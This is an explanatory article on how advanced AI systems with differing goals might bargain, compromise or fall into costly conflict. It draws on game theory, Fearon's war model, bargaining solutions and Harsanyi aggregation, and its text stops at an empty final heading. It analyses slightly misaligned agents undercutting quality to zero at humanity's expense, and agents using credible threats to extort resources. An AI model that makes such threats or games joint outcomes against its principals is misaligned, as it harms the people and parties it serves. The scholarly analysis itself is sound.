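# Cooperation and compromise between advanced AI systems with different goals

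## Why agents with different goals can end up in costly conflict

Researchers working where game theory and AI safety overlap study how advanced AI systems with different goals, each acting for someone else, could share resources, make deals and avoid fights that leave all of them worse off. One system might negotiate contracts for a company, another run part of a state's air defence, a third trade for a private investor, and a fourth pursue values that nobody meant to give it. In this literature, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals. Here it is usually an AI system, and sometimes a human *faction*, a group whose members share values that other groups do not.

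AI systems with different goals may have no reliable authority above them to enforce their promises, as courts do for citizens of a well-run country. They may act for rival states, for example, or act faster than any court could. Fast interactions between algorithms have already gone wrong. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped by about 9 per cent in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role.

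Agents with different goals can still have interests in common. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts situations by how far the parties' interests overlap, from pure common interest, through a broad middle of "mixed motives", to pure conflict. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two actions each and only rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. A third player makes pure conflict rarer still, since two of the three can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third. Agents therefore nearly always have something to gain from cooperating, but achieving that cooperation is hard.

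### Two games and the basic concepts

Game theorists describe such situations with *utilities*, numbers for how much an agent values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent compares its options by their average utility, weighted by probability. Most of the argument below uses two small games. In each cell of their tables, the first number is the utility of the player who chooses the row, and the second is that of the player who chooses the column.

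| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a *dominated action*, meaning that another action does better whatever the opponent does. The same holds for the column player, so both defect and each gets 1. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off.

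Talking does not help, because both players already know everything about the game and neither is penalised for breaking a promise to cooperate. They lack a *credible commitment*, a restriction on one's own future behaviour that the other party has good reason to believe. If the row player binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, the column player defects and collects 3. If the row player instead binds itself to cooperate if and only if the column player does, the column player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues use this to show why a *conditional commitment*, one whose content depends on what the other party does or has committed to, can achieve more than an unconditional one. They add that a conditional commitment is much harder to build, because the agent must bind itself to a whole pattern of behaviour. One way to build it is with programs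 that can read each other, which a later section discusses.

The other game is Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve.

| Chicken | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominated, because a driver does better by daring if the other swerves (5 rather than 3) and by swerving if the other dares (1 rather than −9). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which they dare. Mutual swerving would be a decent compromise at 3 each, but either driver could then get 5 by daring.

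In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Suppose the opponent dares with probability *q*. Daring then brings −9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) on average, and swerving brings *q* + 3(1 − *q*). These averages are equal when *q* is one sixth. If both players dare with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each then gets about 2.67 per game on average, and they crash in about one game in 36.

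If each player in Chicken heads for the equilibrium it prefers, both dare and both get −9, even though each played its part in an equilibrium. Agreeing on which equilibrium to play is the problem of *equilibrium selection*, and until it is solved, nobody can say what the game is worth. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria (2025)* illustrates this with a choice between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them five dollars. Which is better depends on which equilibrium, if any, they would reach.

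Commitment also works differently in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players need the ability to bind themselves. A driver in Chicken who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has made an unconditional commitment, which benefits that driver because the other now does best to swerve. But if both drivers do this at once, neither can swerve and they crash.

### Why a deal should beat a fight

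Real disputes usually involve something to divide, time to talk, and the possibility of a fight if talks fail, so they rarely fit a two-by-two table. The standard treatment comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds it puzzling that wars recur even though they are costly and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever division a war ends in, the parties could have agreed to it at the start and avoided the cost of fighting. Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational or who pass the costs of war on to others, and asks why rational parties who bear those costs themselves would ever fight.

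In Fearon's model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide as they like, and *x* is A's share. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. On average, fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers a deal if *x* is above *p* − *a*, and B, who gets 1 − *x*, prefers one if *x* is below *p* + *b*. Both prefer any split between these limits to fighting, and Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*.

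Suppose two agents have even odds of winning a prize worth 1, and each loses 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer any split that gives one agent between 40 and 60 per cent of the prize and the other the rest. The width of this range equals their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more deals that both prefer.

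The result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Neither party may like gambling, in the sense of preferring an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half. And the prize must be divisible. These assumptions are modest, which makes the puzzle hard to dismiss. The lack of a higher authority to stop them explains why agents *can* fight. But because a fight still leaves both worse off than a deal would, explaining why they do fight also requires identifying what keeps them from the deal.

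Any point in the range would avoid the fight, but A wants 60 per cent and B wants A to have 40. The next section describes the rules theorists have proposed for picking a point.

### Why deals fail all the same

**Private information.** Each party knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. Suppose A and B each have private reasons to put their own chance of winning at 65 per cent. If fighting would cost each of them 10 per cent of the prize, each will refuse any deal that gives it less than 55 per cent, and no split can give both that much. In general, no deal looks acceptable to both when their estimates add up to more than 1 + *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the costs of fighting to A and B as shares of the prize.

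Agents can end up fighting even when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and both know that each has an even chance of winning it in a fight. Fighting would do 0.1 of damage to A, whoever wins, but A doesn't know whether it would do 0.1 or 0.4 to B, and considers the two equally likely. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight over. Demanding 0.6 is safe because B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if fighting would do it 0.4 of damage. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.4 to A on average. Demanding 0.9 therefore gives A an average of 0.65, so a self-interested A makes that demand and accepts a 50 per cent risk of a fight that neither side wants.

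A cannot learn B's costs by asking, because if A eased its demands whenever B claimed low costs, B would claim them whether or not it had them. Fearon therefore attributes such conflict to private information combined with the incentive to misrepresent it. His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view, since the Russians had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Costly signals such as mobilising troops are easier to believe, but they carry a risk of war themselves.

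**Inability to commit.** Both sides may know everything and still fail to reach a deal, because one of them would have reason to break it later. This can happen when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks and 0.35 if B attacks, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A deal must give A at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to keep it from attacking, but no more than 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 to keep B from attacking, so no split deters both. An even split would still be better for both than war, but neither can trust the other to stick to it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to remove every stable deal. He thinks they more often do harm by shrinking the range of stable deals, which makes the other causes of conflict harder to overcome.

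The other case, which he thinks has been more common in history, is a shift in power. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The whole stream is then worth 10. A would win a war with probability 0.5 today and 0.8 from the next period on, and a war costs each side 1. If B fights now, it expects half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If B waits, A will use its new strength to limit B to a tenth of the prize in every later period. Even if A gives B the entire prize today, peace is worth only 1.9 to B. B therefore attacks, although an even split for ever would have given each side 5. In general, B attacks whenever δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *b*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor and *b* is B's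 cost of war.

B fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, and A would gladly promise moderation but cannot make the promise binding. Neither side needs to be greedy or misinformed for this to happen. Fearon notes that the rising side may do well to avoid war by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. The mechanism is relevant to AI because one party's capabilities may grow much faster than another's. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to rival states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem. This conclusion is extrapolated from the model, and there is no case yet to test it on.

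**Goods that cannot be divided.** If the prize is a throne or a holy site, there may be no split in the range to agree on. Fearon considers this logically possible but the weakest of the three causes, because parties can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. He reports that mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) adapts an example by the political scientist Robert Powell to AI. Two parties with a war simulator they both trust could let one simulated war decide who gets the territory. With even odds and our costs, each party expects 0.5 from the simulation, compared with 0.4 from a real war. But the loser of the simulated war could still fight instead of handing over the territory, so Powell (2006) argues that indivisible goods are really a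 commitment problem. He seems right, at least wherever the parties can run a fair lottery.

That leaves information and commitment, and AI could change both. Clifton expects machines to differ from people in how well they can make commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. Any of these differences could make deals easier or threats more credible. He also warns that AI systems, or the humans who direct them, may not behave like the rational parties in the model, in which case the causes Fearon set aside would matter again.

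### Almost aligned agents and a terrible outcome

Building AI systems that want what humanity wants may not prevent costly conflict between them. Systems with exactly the same goal would have nothing to fight over, but Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which having almost the same goal is not enough to avoid it.

Suppose two AI agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the overall quality of the service is the lower of the two. Humanity cares only about overall quality. Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a bonus of 4 if its own part has the lower quality, or 2 if they tie.

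If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both are at 6, each gets 8, and dropping to 5 brings 9. At every level above 0, undercutting a tie by one loses 1 in quality but gains 2 in bonus. The undercutting stops only when both reach 0, the only equilibrium, where neither can gain by raising its quality alone. Humanity gets a service of quality 0 instead of the 7 it could have had, and each agent's payoff falls from 9 to 2. This game is known as the Traveler's Dilemma, and the usual learning algorithms, in which each learner considers only its own payoff, would end up at the same point.

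The same result holds on scales much larger than 7, where a bonus of 4 is only a slight misalignment. With qualities from 0 to 1,000, each agent's utility never differs from the human objective by more than 0.4 per cent of the scale, and the agents still undercut each other all the way to 0. The example can also be read as two agents that are each *perfectly* aligned with their own part of humanity, where the two parts disagree a little. On either reading, aligning each system separately does not guarantee a good result from the systems together. The agents in the example have no means of making a deal, since they choose once, at the same time, and cannot bind themselves. The mechanisms in the following sections try to change these conditions.

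### How cooperative AI became a research field

Before 2020, machine learning's best-known successes in multiplayer games came in chess, go, poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. Two-player games of this kind give agents nothing to gain by cooperating, but they are convenient because any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other, so the problem of selecting an equilibrium doesn't arise.

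Two documents from 2020 set out a different programme. Clifton's research agenda, published in January for the Center on Long-Term Risk, focused on catastrophic failures between very powerful systems: destructive conflict, extortion and the carrying out of threats. The paper by Dafoe and colleagues, who worked mostly at DeepMind, followed in December and covered a wider range of problems, from self-driving cars merging in traffic to pandemic preparedness. It grouped the skills needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It also distinguished "vertical" problems, where an AI system should do what its principal wants, from "horizontal" ones, where several principals count and none has priority. Alignment research mostly deals with vertical problems, and the new field took horizontal ones as its core. The paper later inspired the work of the Cooperative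 AI Foundation, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary page, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

Conitzer and Oesterheld then grounded the programme in *noncooperative* game theory. Despite the name, their aim is cooperation. "Noncooperative" means that the theory does not assume an outside power to enforce agreements, so a deal lasts only if the parties themselves want to keep it. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that cooperation is not always welcome, since customers pay more when competing firms' pricing algorithms learn to cooperate.

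## How the gains from compromise arise and how they can be divided

In Fearon's model, a deal beats a fight because fighting destroys resources. But agents with different values can often gain from a deal even when a fight would destroy nothing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two factions racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to cut that suffering drastically, even if most wildlife habitats disappear. Each faction has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 on average to each.

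Suppose the factions instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They keep some of every species for diversity and add robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. If the ecologists consider this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory, each faction gets 60 for certain instead of 50 on average. Tomasik's case for compromise rests entirely on each side getting more by its own standards, so neither has to give any moral weight to what the other wants.

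### Where the extra value comes from

Gains arise most simply when the parties want different things. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to fill the universe with happy simulated lives and another that wants to fill it with paperclips. The simulations need stars for energy, while the paperclips need planets rich in iron and carbon. Whatever each faction's odds of winning, both do better if the simulation faction gives up planets in return for stars.

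*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds several such differences. Some groups may care more about nearby resources than others do, or want resources sooner. If most people wanted an ordinary utopia and a minority wanted as much total wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get close to the future it most wants. Groups can sometimes also use the same resources to satisfy different values. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. This agreement may satisfy each group far better than half the resources would.

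Gains also arise when a party dislikes risk, or when extra resources matter less to it the more it already has. Expected utility theory represents both with a utility curve that flattens as resources grow. Tomasik gives the extreme example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. She would almost certainly lose a race for the whole universe, but she needs only a tiny slice of it, so a deal raises her chance of getting what she wants from almost zero to almost one. Only one party needs to have such a curve. For example, an insurance policy benefits both sides because a loss of a few million dollars would badly hurt the customer but barely affect the insurer.

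These gains can be very large. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each about 5,000. The deal depends on neither side knowing who will win, because a side that knew it would win would have no reason to agree to the split.

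### Trade between moral views

People could make such deals today. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering. Her friend Paul eats meat and doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to his cause if he becomes a vegetarian. Both think the trade makes the world better, because Paul's small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

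Opponents can gain from trade if they agree about something else. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity campaigning for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one campaigning for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so both would rather give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can benefit both even if they disagree about some of the facts. If each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each regards the two donations together as equivalent to $500 for their own side. Both still gain if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

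Such trades remain rare. In 2012 a website called Repledge.com set out to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the money to charities instead, but it closed before completing any trades, presumably because of legal questions. Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle. Receipts can show whether Victoria has paid, and money in escrow can give her a reason to. But Paul also has to believe that she wouldn't have donated anyway, and Victoria that he wouldn't have given up meat. Ord calls this *counterfactual trust*. Contracts can't provide it, and people may not know what they themselves would have done. Each party needs to know this because the value of any deal depends on what would happen without it.

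### The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

Game theorists build this dependence into their definition of a *bargaining problem*, which has two parts. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities (*u*₁, *u*₂) that the parties could reach by agreement, including by agreeing to toss a coin between two outcomes. The *disagreement point* (*d*₁, *d*₂) is the utility each party gets if bargaining fails. In Tomasik's example it is (50, 50), the average result of the race.

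No party will accept less than its disagreement payoff, and the parties should not settle for one outcome if another is better for both. These two conditions usually leave a range of outcomes along the outer edge of the feasible set, which is called the *Pareto frontier*. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one of them.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

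(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Tomasik applies this to a curved frontier on which the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100 when the welfarists get *w*. With even odds, the product is largest when the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, the disagreement point moves to 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and Tomasik's table puts the largest product at around 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. The welfarists gain 14 and the ecologists 8, because the curve is nearly flat where the welfarists have little, so the ecologists give up little by helping them. The ecologists, as the stronger faction, still end up with far more. Tomasik accepts that such bargains reflect power, whatever people's intuitions about fairness, and considers this unavoidable.

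Nash did not simply pick this formula because it looked reasonable. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- *Pareto optimality.* No feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on the agreement.
- *Symmetry.* If the parties' positions are identical, they get the same utility.
- *Scale invariance.* Changing the units or the zero point in which one party measures its utility does not change the agreement.
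- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some outcomes that the parties were not going to choose become impossible, the agreement stays the same.

Scale invariance matters because a utility scale is arbitrary. A faction could otherwise gain by doubling all its numbers.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three conditions but replaced the fourth. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most that each party could get if the other received only its disagreement payoff. Their rule picks the point on the frontier where

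(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂)

Each party thus gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

Suppose factions A and B divide a resource and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility equals its share, *x*. B's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − *x*), so B gains most from the first few units. The frontier is the same as in Tomasik's example, with A in place of the ecologists, but the disagreement point is zero for both.

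Nash's rule maximises *x*√(1 − *x*). Starting from an even split, moving one percentage point of the resource to A raises A's utility by 2 per cent and lowers B's by only about 1 per cent, so the product rises. The two effects balance, and the product is largest, when A gets 66.7 per cent and B gets 33.3 per cent.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each faction the same fraction of the utility it would get from the whole resource. That utility is 1 for both, so *x* = √(1 − *x*). A therefore gets 61.8 per cent of the resource and B gets 38.2 per cent, which gives each faction 61.8 per cent of its maximum utility.

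The difference comes from the fourth condition. Suppose a law bars A from holding more than 70 per cent. Nash's division is unaffected, since 66.7 per cent is still allowed. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A's best case falls to 0.7, which cuts A's share from 61.8 to 49.7 per cent. Many people would find this cut odd, because the law still allows the old division.

Nash's rule can leave a party worse off even when the available deals improve for it. Suppose two parties can choose an outcome worth 0.75 to each, an outcome worth 1 to either one and nothing to the other, or any lottery over these three outcomes. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both give each party 0.75. Now add an option worth 1 to the first party and 0.7 to the second. For any positive payoff to the first party, the second could now get more than before, yet Nash's rule picks the new option and cuts the second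 party's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule raises it to 0.77. Their replacement condition, called *monotonicity*, rules out such losses by requiring that if more deals become feasible and one party's best case stays the same, the other party must not end up worse off.

Which rule rational bargainers would follow depends on their bargaining procedure. Nash's rule has some support from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who showed that when two parties take turns making offers and lose something by delaying, their equilibrium division approaches Nash's as they become more patient. But if they submit demands at the same time, and get nothing when the demands are incompatible, every division on the frontier is an equilibrium. People in experiments have not consistently followed either rule.

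### When each party insists on its own idea of fairness

Suppose A is built to insist on Nash's rule and B on Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A demands 66.7 per cent of the resource and B demands 38.2 per cent. The demands add up to about 105 per cent, so both get nothing. This happens even though neither is mistaken about the facts and each follows a rule that mathematicians have derived from reasonable conditions.

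Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this *normative disagreement*, a disagreement over the principles for choosing among deals that benefit everyone. It could arise if two companies separately trained systems to negotiate for them, each with its own idea of a fair outcome, and the systems first met after deployment. More rules than Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are available. In the same division between A and B, four well-known ones give these shares:

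| Rule | What it does | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives each the same fraction of its best case | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of utilities | 75% | 25% |
| Egalitarian | Maximises the smaller gain | 61.8% | 38.2% |

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules also require the factions to agree on how to compare their utilities. If B measured its utility in units half the size, all its numbers would double, and the utilitarian rule would give B the entire resource.

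Stastny and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total payoff, 5 rather than 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 rather than 1. Tossing a fair coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the Nash product. Each option is supported by a reasonable principle, and these principles lead to different choices because the players' payoffs are asymmetric. If the two concerts were worth 3 and 2 to one player and 2 and 3 to the other, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial principle.

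Stastny and colleagues then tested what happens when agents learn to cooperate separately and meet later. The agents were small neural networks and simple learners, with designs years older than those of today's AI agents. Some used LOLA, an algorithm in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that learns to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes a partner it detects defecting. The agents played four repeated games. Two, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins, had one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two were the asymmetric concert game and a coin game in which the cooperative outcome favoured one player.

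In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the asymmetric games, they did somewhat worse than partners trained together, even when both agents pursued the same kind of welfare. They did much worse when they pursued different kinds.

In the asymmetric coin game, how well two agents with different aims cooperated depended heavily on which agent had which aim. A score of 1 meant that the players did as well as possible by some welfare measure used in the experiment, and 0 meant that cooperation had failed completely. Two tit-for-tat agents that both maximised the total payoff scored 0.82, and two that also penalised inequality scored 0.95. When one agent had each aim, they scored 0.12 with the aims assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. A likely explanation is that the norms clash only if each requires its holder to take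 more than the other agent's norm allows, and not if each requires its holder to concede.

Stastny and colleagues also built *norm-adaptive* agents, which accept several measures of welfare. If such an agent finds that its partner is following a different norm, it picks again from the measures it accepts, and it punishes only real defection. Making one of the two clashing agents adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to either 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one was adaptive.

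These experiments show that the problem can occur, but they give little evidence of how often it will. The experimenters chose the norms by hand and gave each agent full knowledge of the other's rewards. They also discarded some training runs, including runs of the concert game in which agents meant to maximise the total had learned the equal outcome instead.

An agent that accepts either norm will end up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one, so every agent has some reason to be stubborn. Stastny and colleagues prove that no design can entirely remove this incentive. Suppose the row player in the concert game follows a strategy from an equilibrium at Bach, and the column player follows one from an equilibrium at Stravinsky. The row player cannot get more than 2, because otherwise it would have had a reason to abandon the Stravinsky equilibrium, which would then not have been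 an equilibrium. By the same argument, the column player cannot get more than 1. An agent that does better than this against stubborn partners must be using a strategy that someone can exploit. A later section describes agreements that don't require a shared idea of fairness.

### Values that leave little to trade

Compromise offers less when the parties want the same resources for incompatible purposes and do not mind risk. Suppose one machine wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, a guaranteed two thirds of the resources is worth exactly as much to it as fighting for all of them. Tomasik notes that neither machine then gains from a deal, unless fighting uses up resources. If somebody invents a staple that can hold a paperclip inside it, the staple maker has something to offer and a reason to ask for more than a third.

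Some agents would prefer the race to a compromise. Suppose an agent values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. An even chance of getting all the matter *M* is worth *M*²/2 to it on average, while a guaranteed half is worth *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. A more familiar difficulty is that people who hold something sacred tend to become less willing to compromise when offered money for it. They are more open to trading one sacred value for another.

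Forethought is more worried about values that are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. If two groups with linear values each want to turn matter into a different, very specific thing, no hybrid is likely to satisfy both much better than dividing the resources between them. Having similar values does not help, since two people who both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

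How far this limits compromise depends on how common linear values become. Few people hold them today, but Forethought suggests that this could change if AI helps people reflect on their values, or if people become so rich that their only remaining wants are ones that can never be fully satisfied. Tomasik's example of stars and planets shows that even linear agents can gain from compromise when they need different raw materials. But that gain would shrink if advanced technology made it easy to turn one kind of resource into another.

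### Threats

A bargaining solution starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail, so each has a reason to improve its own fallback or worsen the other's. Suppose that, in the division between A and B, faction A credibly commits to retaliate if there is no deal. Retaliation would lower A's payoff by 0.1 and leave B at −0.5 instead of 0. A's share rises from 66.7 to about 79 per cent under Nash's rule, and from 61.8 to about 68 per cent under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Being able to make the threat gives A resources that would otherwise go to B, even though A never has to carry it out.

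Nash studied a game in which each party first chooses a threat and the bargaining solution then determines the payoffs. Neither his solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's distinguishes a fallback a party would have had anyway from one it created for extortion.

Moral trade creates an incentive for a milder form of the same behaviour. Ord points out that somebody who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. That reply works for voluntary offers, but the target of a threat can lose even if nobody wants to trade with the person making it.

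Forethought considers threats a serious problem for its otherwise hopeful view. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. On many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more than good ones of the same size, or take fewer resources to produce. If so, carrying out threats could wipe out most of the value of the future, even if it used only a small fraction of all resources. Forethought does not assume that a legal system would solve this, since it is unclear whether all parties would agree to one that reliably prevented threats.

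### Parties too weak to be worth a deal

A weak party can still gain from a bargain. On Tomasik's curve, if the welfarists have a 1 per cent chance of winning, Nash's rule raises their payoff from 1 to about 6. But the ecologists would get 99 on average without a deal, so they would gain less than one point from it. If they would lose more than that by negotiating and policing the agreement, they will do without it.

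The same thing happens in the example of the United States and China. With even odds, each side would accept as little as 100 of the 10,000 units, which leaves a wide range of possible deals. If one side has a 99 per cent chance of winning, it will refuse anything below about 9,120 units. Both sides will accept an even split only while each side's chance of winning is roughly between 8 and 92 per cent. Forethought therefore argues that rivals should expect to gain more from an early deal than from waiting to see who pulls ahead.

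A party that expects to grow has a reason to wait. Tomasik compares such a party to a start-up deciding whether to sell. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a lot and should not settle early for small concessions. But a party that waits may lose a better deal than it can get later. The online discount company Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that.

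An early deal also faces the commitment problem that Fearon described, because the side that pulls ahead may no longer want to keep it.

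## One system that serves several parties, and agents that merge their goals

Parties that doubt a deal will last could build a single system to act for all of them, with the compromise as its goal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the examples of an office assistant that a team controls, household robots that answer to a family, and a security system that several companies or nations share. They are most concerned about two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. If the nations cannot agree on what the joint system should do, each may build its own and race the other, which leaves both with less time for safety.

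### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual proposal is to have the joint system maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

It rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility. He also assumed the Pareto principle, under which the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do, and that everybody assigns the same probabilities to events. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

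We can see why by plotting each policy the system could follow as a point, with its value to A on one axis and its value to B on the other. The system can also toss a weighted coin to choose between two policies, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is achievable, and the region of achievable points has no dents. We can therefore draw a straight line through any point on the region's outer edge so that the whole region lies on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for A and B, and a system with those weights can do no better than that point.

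In the earlier example where A and B divide a resource, a system that gives A's utility a weight of 0.46 and B's a weight of 0.54 would choose Nash's division. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, it would choose Kalai and Smorodinsky's. So the parties can bargain once, over the weights, and leave everything else to the system. The theorem does not determine which weights they should choose. Putting all the weight on A is also Pareto optimal, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out, but B would never agree to it.

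Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation, but the economist Amartya Sen later objected that it was hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. One reason for doubt, which Dietrich (2021) mentions in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, is that numbers describing how people choose between gambles may not measure how well off they are. Agents that only want an efficient deal can ignore this dispute, since they only need the numbers to represent what each of them would choose.

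A weighted sum can still fail to produce a deal that both parties would accept. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. Each gets 0 otherwise. Suppose a joint system would succeed with probability 0.9 if it tried to make paperclips and 0.8 if it tried to make staples. With equal weights it would always try to make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to join.

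Both AIs might accept a fair coin toss between the two plans. But a system that maximises expected utility never values a coin toss above the better of its two outcomes. Adjusting the weights on the two AIs' goals until the plans tie would only make the system indifferent between them. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might only agree to merge into an AI that is irrational under standard decision theory. The parties can avoid this problem by tossing the coin before the system starts work and binding the system to the result, which Critch and Russell's framework allows.

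### When the parties believe different things

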